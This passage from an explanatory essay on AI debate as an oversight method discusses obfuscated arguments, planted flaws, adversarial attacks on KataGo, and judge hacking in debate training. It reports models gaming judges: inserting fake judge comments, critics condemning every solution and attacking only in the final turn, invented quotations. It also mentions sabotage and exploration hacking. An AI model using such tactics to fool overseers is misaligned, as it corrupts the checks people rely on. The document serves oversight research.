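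Obfuscated arguments undermine that hope. Barnes and Christiano argued that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA (Merlin-Arthur). A question belongs to MA if a "yes" answer has a proof of manageable length that a checker can verify in a manageable time, using random choices if needed and with at most a small chance of error. In practice, someone has to be able to write down the whole argument and someone else has to be able to check it.

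A reader of *Debate update* suggested having both debaters write out detailed arguments at the start and quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this would work and was close to how debate would probably run in practice, but would take time proportional to the argument's length.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, shows how much efficiency debate loses when neither side can find the flaw in an argument. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, so a complete explanation has 1,000,000 steps. If the critic can name the wrong step, the model only has to write out its original 1,000 steps and the 1,000 that explain the disputed one. But if one step is wrong and neither side knows which, the critic needs the model to explain all of them, which takes the full 1,000,000 steps.

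For the payment system, writing everything out would mean documenting why each piece of code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider that a significant sacrifice, and designed prover-estimator debate partly to avoid it. In that form of debate, the author loses if neither side can find the flaw.

Some knowledge cannot be written out. Barnes told Filan that a model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To justify the rule in a debate, the model would have to show how well the rule worked on all the training data, which the model no longer remembers. Long experience is a kind of preparation, but much of an honest debater's experience may be useless for convincing the judge.

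### Unknown flaws and planted ones

The basic form of the problem does not depend on unequal preparation, because both debaters are equally ignorant of the flaw. The effect of extra preparation depends on how much work it takes to find the flaw. Suppose the case for the payment system's safety has 10,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the author and critic can each check 100 steps in half an hour. With half an hour, the critic has a 1% chance of finding the mistake, while the author, with fifty hours, could have checked every step.

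A flaw that takes a few minutes to find is not much of a problem, because the critic will probably find it. If a flaw would take years to find, the author doesn't know where it is either, so its fifty hours of preparation give it little advantage. The gap in preparation matters most for flaws that take between half an hour and fifty hours to find, because only the author has time to find them. An author that finds one can fix it, and often that will be the easiest way to get the code accepted. The danger arises when fixing the flaw would take more effort than defending it, or when the author wants it to be there.

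*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes misleading arguments that seem plausible and take a lot of counter-argument to refute. A dishonest debater can use them to stall until the judge gives up and goes with a first impression, even if the critic still has time to respond.

In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one participant suggested that a weak form of the problem is common. When a task asks for the best option, a debater will offer the best it has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up something better. Usually an opponent with more resources would win, so a supervisor could run the debate twice, give each side the larger budget once, and see whether the result changes. Factoring is harder to handle because the gap between having nothing and having a factor is extremely wide.

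An author that created a hard problem can also know the answer without having solved it. Anyone who picks two large primes and multiplies them knows the factors of the result. Multiplying the two 135-digit primes that make up RSA-896 takes a computer a fraction of a second, whereas recovering them took about 30 GPU-years. Researchers call such a hidden shortcut a trapdoor. Similarly, a programmer who deliberately puts a defect into a large body of code knows where it is without searching.

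Equal time would not remove this advantage. A critic with the same fifty hours as the author still could not factor a number the author made in an instant. By the rough test given earlier, a planted flaw therefore counts as private information, not preparation, even though the author created it before the exchange began. Giving the critic more hours is a sensible remedy when the author found the flaw by working longer, but it may not help at all when the author planted it.

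An author who knows where the flaw is can also steer the judge away from it, which helps most in short arguments. If one step in 40 is wrong, 20 random checks have a 50% chance of finding it, but if the author chooses which 20 steps the judge checks, the chance falls to zero. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, 20 random checks would almost certainly miss it anyway. An author who plants a flaw also takes a risk, because its memory or working notes may reveal the location. That risk is absent when neither side knows where the flaw is, since no amount of questioning can then reveal it.

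Only some hard problems allow the person who sets them to plant an answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this with cryptographic hash functions, which turn an input into a scrambled output that nobody knows how to reverse. Suppose the task is to find an input that produces a given output. If the output is fixed in advance, the person setting the task has to search like everyone else. If they can choose the output, they can pick an input first and use its output as the target.

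The post tries to use trapdoors to help the honest side. In the factoring example, the honest debater would multiply two primes of its own choosing and show the product to a fresh copy of the opponent that knows nothing about the debate. If the copy claims that an interval has no factor when it does, the honest debater can prove it wrong. This works only if the copy cannot tell the new number from the ones it would normally face. A reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". One of the post's authors agreed that the protocol was incomplete, because such an answer should count against the opponent only if the two problems are equally hard, and they had no useful way to formalize equal difficulty.

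### How often it happens

The best evidence that obfuscated arguments arise in practice still comes from the physics debates. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying, and published examples about a melting iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each, they saw no easy way to find the flaw except by going through every claim, and at the early branches it was unclear which half of the argument contained it.

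When a reader asked whether other experts had been shown these arguments to see if they could find the flaws, Barnes answered that the team had not done so systematically. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of such arguments and looked them over, but had not established the result firmly enough that others should necessarily believe it. Barnes was still pessimistic and expected that people could become good at producing these arguments with practice. If so, the number of flaws that an opponent cannot find would depend on preparation. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater could already be ambiguous or change the subject.

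One commenter on the 2024 post was more hopeful. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many claims. This is easy with prime numbers but may often be hard elsewhere, in a way that people could recognize. A long false story may also contradict itself fairly quickly. This too is an intuition, and nobody has yet shown which subjects allow obfuscated arguments.

Researchers still treated the problem as serious in 2025. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls it the main way debate could fail to give the answer that a full examination of the argument would give. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the search for a remedy as active research. Neither estimates how often the problem occurs.

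No published experiment appears to measure how often language models produce arguments whose flaw neither side can find in time, and the usual tests are poorly suited to finding them. Many early debate experiments used short stories, where an honest debater could often expose a false claim by quoting a sentence. A benchmark built from errors that someone found will also leave out those that take too much work to find, unless the experimenters plant them.

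## Preparing against a known opponent: evidence from game-playing AI

An author can also prepare by studying its critic, which may consistently miss flaws that another reviewer would quickly notice. In the payment example, the author and the critic are copies of one model, so the author can run the critic any number of times before the exchange. Games offer the clearest measurements of how much such preparation helps, because researchers can train one program specifically to beat another and count the wins.

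### Best responses and exploitability

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves, possibly with some randomness. In a two-player zero-sum game, two strategies are in equilibrium if neither player could score more by changing strategy while the other's stayed the same. The best response to a strategy is whatever scores highest against it. Write v(π, σ) for the average score of strategy π against strategy σ, b(π) for the best response to π, and v* for the score π's player would get if both sides played perfectly. Then

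exploitability of π = v* − v(π, b(π))

or, in words, how far the strategy falls below the result of perfect play when it meets the opponent best prepared for it.

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, then v* = 0. Suppose a player plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. Always playing rock would break even, and always playing scissors would lose 0.1 per game. Paper is therefore the best response, and the first player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who plays each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

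The opponent can make this gain only by knowing about the bias towards rock. An observer would need to see about 200 rounds to clearly distinguish a player who chooses rock 40% of the time from an unbiased player, who chooses it one-third of the time. Someone who meets the player for a single game cannot detect the bias in time, but someone with a copy of the player can run the 200 rounds beforehand.

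Always playing paper loses every game to scissors, so its exploitability is 1, ten times that of the player it beats. An equilibrium strategy, by contrast, is safe against everyone but only draws with an opponent who always plays rock. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) saw the same thing in *Approximate Exploitability*. When a nearly perfect strategy played a weak learned one, it won only 30% of what a best response could have won in a simplified form of poker, and 87% in Liar's Dice. Results between two players are therefore weak evidence of how either would do against an opponent that had prepared for it.

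### Estimating exploitability in large games

To calculate exploitability exactly, a computer has to work through the whole game. This is barely feasible for two-player poker with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for poker without bet limits (about 10¹⁶⁰) or Go (about 10¹⁷⁰).

Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, trained an approximate best response instead. Once one player's strategy is fixed, that player can be treated as part of the environment, and a program can learn to beat that player by ordinary reinforcement learning. The trained program's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, because the true best response would do at least as well. In the two small games where they could also calculate exploitability exactly, the bound was between 86% and nearly 100% of the true value.

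A lower bound can show that a player has a weakness but can't rule one out. In chess, the method learned to beat an early copy of a program but failed against copies with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues believed that it failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The later copies may have had weaknesses that the method could not find.

Very different players can be equally exploitable. A strong chess program that loses to one ingenious line of play and a program that always resigns are both as exploitable as possible, because the best response to each wins every time. How much training an attacker needs is often more informative than how much it eventually wins.

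Their main success was in Go, in which players place stones to surround territory and can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. They attacked their own replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) report results from a later version of the work in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 search visits per move. A visit is roughly one position examined while choosing a move.

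In the games published in 2020, however, the attacker won through a quirk of scoring. It reached final positions that counted as wins under computer rules, but human players would have removed its dead stones and given the game to the replica. This left open whether a very strong program could have a weakness in its play that an attacker could exploit with little effort.

### The attack on KataGo

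Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, it had learned by playing against itself. The attacker could use only legal moves during a game. While preparing, it could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but it could not inspect the network's weights. KataGo stayed fixed throughout each contest, so it did not learn from its losses.

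The attacker trained only on its own moves in games against KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random play, so it would have lost every game against the full program. Timbers and colleagues had failed in chess for this reason. Wang and colleagues instead trained the attacker against early, weak copies of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved. These copies were easy to get because KataGo's developers had published the program's whole training history.

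Training the first attacker used 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo, and the attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. KataGo had trained under those rules, but the trick still depended on how a computer counts the final position. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing in such positions, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

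They then trained a second attacker against the corrected program, and it won through play alone. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. KataGo had many opportunities to save the stones, but it misjudged the position in the same way each time.

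The second attacker used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and examined 600 positions per move. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for KataGo to play well above the best humans. In sets of 50 games, it won 82% when KataGo examined a million positions per move and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. At ten million, KataGo was searching more than 16,000 times as much as the attacker, and a single move would take over an hour on a powerful home computer. With only 50 games, the 72% could plausibly be anything from the high fifties to the low eighties. Even so, searching more during play clearly helped KataGo, but it still lost most games.

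KataGo beats strong humans and the attacker beats KataGo, yet amateur Go players could beat the attacker. KataGo also had about seven times as much training compute as the attacker, but its training had to prepare it for Go in general, whereas the attacker's prepared it for one opponent. A critic could likewise lose to an author with less training and less time if the author knows which errors the critic makes.

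### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began defending the program against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. This worked against the existing attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version searching just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, for about half as long as it had first needed. Its win rate rose again, to 47% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when it searched 100,000.

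Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence for longer and tried two others. The second defence was iterated training, in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They suspected that the older design might be making rings hard to recognize.

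They judged each defence by training new attackers against it. The 27% figure in the table below comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Positions the program examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
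| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of iterated training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of iterated training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of iterated training | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

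Each defence stopped some known attacks but lost to at least one new one. The new attackers again took less compute to train than their targets. The one that won 91% of games used 6% of its target's training compute, and the one that won 81% used less than 5%. Most still used rings, with differences in shape that human players could easily handle. The transformer even lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

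Extra search protected against one attacker much better than another. After iterated training, searching eight times as many positions cut the separate attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%, but the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games at a much higher search setting. A longer deadline may similarly help a critic defeat one prepared line of attack and barely help against another, so a test with a single attacker could give a badly misleading estimate of how much the extra time helps.

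In the iterated training, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against, and the next attacker usually beat that defender. The advantage went to whichever side had prepared most recently against a fixed opponent. By the rough test given earlier, the attacker's advantage counts as preparation, because a modest amount of suitable training removed it. But the defender had to know what to train against, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them.

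Each percentage point of wins took more compute against a program that had trained on ring positions than against one that had not. This gave Wang and colleagues some hope that enough defensive training might eventually make KataGo require too much compute to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggested training against many more kinds of attacker, or using methods that aim more directly at equilibrium, such as those used in successful poker programs. They did not test these in Go.

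### Since 2024

These studies describe old versions of KataGo, whose update log records new software and additional networks in 2025. In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the program's creator says KataGo now judges the vast majority of the ring positions that caused trouble correctly, because its training has included many more examples. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Ring positions vary in too many ways for examples to cover them all, and a neural network seems to need a great many examples to learn an idea that a person can grasp from a few.

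Newer network designs also help. Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated transformer layers with layers of the older kind in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). They had the original attacker play 30 games from each of 24 openings in which a ring had already formed. It succeeded in 70.4% of games against a network of the older design and in 23.9% against the mixed one. But the attacker had trained against KataGo, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new one against their network. The earlier defences had also looked good until someone trained a new attacker against them.

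Nobody appears to have published a newly trained attack on the KataGo networks of 2025 or 2026, so their exploitability is unknown. The older results still show that a program can play far better than any human and yet have a weakness that an opponent can find with a fraction of the compute used to train the program.

### How far the analogy holds

The rules of Go determine the winner exactly, so the attacker could win only by making KataGo play badly. A debate judge makes mistakes, so a dishonest debater can prepare to exploit the judge as well as the opponent. In that respect, debate should be easier to exploit than Go. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it seemed a favourable case for defence, since the legal moves are limited and the programs are far stronger than any human. A debater using ordinary language has far more moves available.

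A judge can also catch a problem that the critic misses, whereas KataGo played without help. People can learn to recognize a threatened ring quickly, so a mediocre human player could probably have warned KataGo of the danger in many of the games it lost. Similarly, a judge or a second reviewer much weaker than the critic might notice a flaw in the payment system that the critic consistently overlooks. This would help only when the flaw is easy to see for anyone without the critic's particular weakness, so it would not help with obfuscated arguments, which are hard for everyone.

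The KataGo attack is also much less effective against an unfamiliar opponent. Without retraining, the second attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Choosing a critic that the author has had no chance to study might therefore help, but a person was able to carry the attack over to another program. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the idea from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. The expert also beat Leela Zero. A language model that could describe a critic's weakness in words might likewise be able to use it against other critics, but the Go experiments did not test this.

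KataGo was frozen during each contest, whereas two debaters may both keep training. After KataGo's developers improved the program, the attacker needed more than 1,100 GPU-days of retraining to start winning again. A critic that was updated faster than an attacker could retrain would be harder to exploit by retraining. But models often go some time between updates, and an author with a copy of the current critic may be able to exploit it without any training.

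Suppose the author has 20 flawed versions of the payment code and the critic catches 90% of such flaws. If the critic's misses are random, the author gains nothing by testing the versions on its copy of the critic first, because whichever one it submits still has a 10% chance of passing. If the critic always misses the same flaws, and each version independently has a 10% chance of containing one, the author has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one version that will pass. The author's gain from preparing therefore depends on both how predictable the critic's errors are and how often it makes them.

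This can happen even when the author does not intend to deceive anyone. An author that revises its code until a copy of the critic finds nothing wrong will remove only the flaws that the critic can detect. The code will probably be much better, but the critic's later approval will be weak evidence about whether other flaws remain. A person reading that approval could easily mistake it for an independent check.

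### Showing that training has reached an equilibrium

The Go results bear directly on a plan for using debate in practice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. In this sketch, the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the fear is that it might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

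The argument has four main steps: (1) training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium of the whole game; (2) at such an equilibrium, at most a small fraction of the agent's answers are wrong; (3) continued training keeps that fraction small during use; and (4) errors this rare cannot cause unacceptable harm. At the equilibrium, neither debater could noticeably raise its expected reward by changing its general policy, meaning how it would act across all debates. If a dishonest author could win much more often by preparing against the critic, the first step would be false.

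Buhl and colleagues divide that step into three claims. A suitable equilibrium must exist for debaters with realistic computing limits, training must have settled, and the point where it settled must be close to an equilibrium of the whole game. For the second claim, they would look for diminishing returns from further training and check that the outputs seem roughly reasonable. KataGo shows why the third claim needs separate evidence. It played superbly after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, yet an attacker with a small fraction of that compute could beat it almost every time.

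The sketch offers little evidence for the third claim. Computers can efficiently solve certain small games of a related kind, called Stackelberg games, but debate is too large for a computer to write out in full. Buhl and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some high-scoring strategy during training so that training will not reinforce it. They call this mostly a hunch and acknowledge that training might simply get stuck.

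KataGo gives some reason to take that simpler failure more seriously. Ring positions were rare in its games against itself, and it had learned rules of thumb that worked almost everywhere else. Nobody has suggested that it was hiding good moves from its trainers. Tseng and colleagues proposed that playing only against itself may have discouraged exploration and left it in a local equilibrium. Many debate proposals also use two copies of one model, which could share a weakness that neither has practice exploiting. Evidence that a debater had not deliberately held back would not rule out such a weakness.

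One of the tests that the sketch proposes is very close to the Go experiments. The developer would freeze the debater that proposes arguments, train its opponent further, and see whether the frozen debater's reward falls substantially. To study preparation against a critic, the developer would freeze the critic and train a dishonest author instead. A large gain for the author would disprove the equilibrium claim, but a small gain would support it only to the extent that the attack was serious.

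Such a test can easily give false comfort, as Tseng and colleagues found. Three of the nine defenders in their iterated training looked fairly resistant because the attackers trained against them had done poorly. The last attacker in the series then beat all of those defenders, and the researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. A developer reporting a failed attack would therefore need to say how much compute it used, how many starting points it tried and whether it could practise on weaker versions of the critic. Successful attacks in Go used between 0.13% and 26% of the target's training compute, so a developer who stopped at 1% would have missed many of them.

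The second step of the safety case, the limit on wrong answers, also depends on the opponent. A critic that misses flaws in 1% of ordinary cases would miss about 10 in 1,000 flawed pieces of work. If a prepared author could steer 60% of those cases towards the critic's weak spots, the critic would miss at least 600. KataGo's errors in ring positions hardly affected its results in normal play, but the attacker created such positions in nearly every game. An error rate measured against ordinary opponents can therefore be far too low for a prepared one.

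Continued training is meant to correct this kind of shift. Under the sketch, the developer would put every answer and action through debate and retrain the models regularly. If the judge recognized the resulting errors, an author could exploit a weakness only until the next update. Otherwise, retraining would reward the author for those errors. The plan also accepts some errors between updates, so Buhl and colleagues limit it to settings where serious harm would take many bad actions.

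For a finished research paper, the sketch adds a stricter check. The developer would train a separate checker, debate the paper several times, and use the paper only if it won every debate. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of surviving each debate, its chance of surviving five would be one in 100,000. But if the 10% were the chance that the paper contained an error the checker always missed, a paper that survived the first debate would survive all five, and the overall chance would still be 10%. Repetition helps to the extent that the checker's mistakes vary between debates, whereas KataGo made the same mistake in game after game.

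## Preparing against the judge

Unlike KataGo's attacker, a debater can also win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. Researchers call this judge hacking. A debater can become good at it without deliberately studying the judge, because ordinary debate training gives it plenty of practice.

### What a fixed judge teaches a debater

Training reinforces whatever scores well, and an argument that wins because the judge missed a mistake gets the same score as one that wins because it is correct.

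Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Its average score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If the model learns to answer 70% of questions correctly, its score rises to 0.72. If it instead learns a writing style that gets 80% of its wrong answers accepted, its score rises to 0.86 with no gain in accuracy. Training will tend to favour the writing style unless it is much harder to learn.

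Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this in its simplest form, with one model, no opponent and a judge that never changed. Two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, practised grade-school mathematics problems. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer, and had to say whether the solution's final answer was right. Wang then tested the models on 200 new problems. The smaller model's results after 150 training steps were:

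| Judge (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

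When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers, its accuracy after 150 steps was 32%. The short training run therefore could not teach it much mathematics under any reward, but the judges' rewards caused the falls to 2% and 9%. The larger model gained 5.4 percentage points with the correct-answer reward and made no detectable gain with any judge.

Judge hacking also began early. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model needed about 26 steps of 64 attempts each, or roughly 1,700 attempts, to raise the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers halfway from its original level to 100%. Many of the accepted wrong answers looked ordinary. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one in which the larger model got every step right except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

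What a model learns about a judge is also easier to reuse than what it learns about a question. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, describes a test in which models were trained on only a fifth of the mathematics problems. The smaller set hurt performance on new problems much more when models were rewarded for correct answers than when a judge set the reward. The paper suggests that a judge may make the same errors on all kinds of questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A debater has to steer the exchange towards its prepared replies, but it may be able to use a judge's weakness wherever the exchange goes.

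### Equal training, unequal benefit

Even if both debaters train against the same judge for the same time, a trick that works equally well for either side helps the dishonest one more. Suppose the honest debater wins 80% of debates on the merits. Both debaters then learn a trick that decides half of all debates regardless of the facts, and each is equally likely to benefit from it. The honest debater now wins 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% of debates, because the trick reverses more of its wins than its losses.

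A trick that works only for false answers does more damage. For example, the judge may hold a mistaken belief that makes the false answer sound right. If such a trick decides half of all debates, the honest debater wins only 40%.

Judges often make one kind of error more than the other. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small language models as judges, roughly 60–65% of errors were acceptances of a wrong answer. A critic can push the judge toward the opposite error, rejecting a correct answer, because its reward always depends on persuading the judge that the answer is wrong.

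Knowing the truth may not be enough to overcome a judge's errors. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

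### Two training experiments in 2026

In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported that training debaters against copies of themselves, on questions about short stories, made a judge more accurate. In the 2026 experiments, the models produced their own answers instead of arguing an assigned side, so researchers could see whether debate training improved those answers.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August, one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both proposer and critic. The proposer solved a competition mathematics problem, the critic replied in at most 50 to 150 words, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout, judged whether the proposer's final answer was correct. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself, slightly more than the debating model at the start, but the debating model soon overtook it. The researchers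 sampled eight verdicts per debate. The proposer's reward was the fraction of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining fraction.

They compared this with training the proposer on the judge's score without a critic, and with training it on the correct answers. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the correct answers, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's score and training on the correct answers. The two-point difference comes from three training runs without a critic and four with one, and the statistical test overstates how certain that difference is because it treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

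The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, the judge's score kept rising while accuracy fell. The proposer learned to put fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained a much better guide to the truth.

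*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses, as concurrent work, a similar experiment from July 2026 that used smaller models and easier problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. In the longer of two formats, the proposer offered a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied and the critic had the last word. The proposer's accuracy rose, and it ended up more accurate than a proposer trained without a critic but less accurate than one trained on correct answers. This comparison uses a single run of each kind.

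The judge did worse than in the August experiment. After about 50 training steps, its verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it had begun to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer in its first turn and attacked only in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. Those 50 steps took about 25,600 debates, at 512 per step, and cost around $125, based on the researchers' estimate of $2.50 per step. When a copy of the debaters' model served as the judge, accuracy fell more slowly and by less.

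In both experiments, the proposer's answers improved even though the critic learned to exploit the judge, but the judge's verdicts held up in only one. The word limit may explain much of this difference. In the August researchers' early runs, which had no word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers now think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. But the two experiments also used different models, problems and speaking orders, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

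The critic's advantage came from speaking second, not from more training, since one model played both roles. The proposer needs a solution that survives any objection, while the critic sees the solution before choosing its attack. In the post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, two of the researchers accept this imbalance to some extent, because they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts.

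That reasoning suits training better than the payment example, where an engineer will use the critic's argument to decide whether to merge the code. If the critic attacks sound and unsound code equally hard, its argument doesn't help the engineer tell them apart. At first, the engineer would reject good code, which is safer than accepting bad code. But an engineer who sees the critic raise false alarms every day will probably start to ignore it, and will then miss real problems.

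Some of the August results are more encouraging. When the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. They call this a relatively mild test because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one merely told to give wrong answers.

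They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The proposer on its own hacked this weaker judge sooner, but letting it rebut the critic brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. The rebuttal helped even though both sides' tactics got worse, with the critic inventing quotations and the proposer answering with capital letters and accusations.

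In preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside the proposer gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. A frozen critic is a fixed target, like KataGo, so the proposer may have learned to get past both the critic and the judge. The researchers concluded that the proposer and critic have to train together. However, in experiments that imitate training by sampling many critiques and keeping the best, optimizing the critic has added little.

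### Weaknesses a judge starts with

Training against a judge exposes weaknesses the judge already had. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the likely sources of systematic error in human judges.

To study prior beliefs, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. They chose human judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Across all their experiments, they collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

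The rise in human accuracy reported earlier shows that debate can correct people who start out mistaken. When model judges had no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, probably not by chance.

The researchers also told some judge models to adopt a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. When they gave it the true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, so debate moved it further towards its assigned belief in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, going from 3.5% to 20.2% after starting with the false belief. The prompts told the judge both to keep to a perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so the differences may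 partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

In an earlier experiment, debate helped people more when their initial beliefs were correct. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points. The gain was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptical judges who had initially misjudged the claims.

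The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments had not prepared against these judges, so the results show how much judges' beliefs matter when no one is trying to exploit them. A debater that knew a judge held a false belief could build its case around that belief, and the honest debater would have only a few hundred words to overturn it.

A developer might try to limit the damage by acting only on confident verdicts. Among the human judges, accuracy rose from 61.3% overall to 74.0% for those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. But in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A debater trained to raise judges' confidence could make that confidence a less useful signal of accuracy.

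In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), as Carro and colleagues describe it, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates. These debates break a claim into smaller ones until the dispute reaches something the judge can assess. The outcome depends on how the judge performs on the worst claim that a debater can steer it to, which a test on typical claims doesn't measure. Voudouris and colleagues call for solutions and suggest that juries with diverse members might help.

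### Stronger, hidden and varied judges

The simplest change is to use a better judge. Wang's smaller model ended up getting 99% of its wrong answers past the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 86% past the 3-billion one and 47% past the 7-billion one. But size is a poor guide to a judge's quality across model families. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted 76%.

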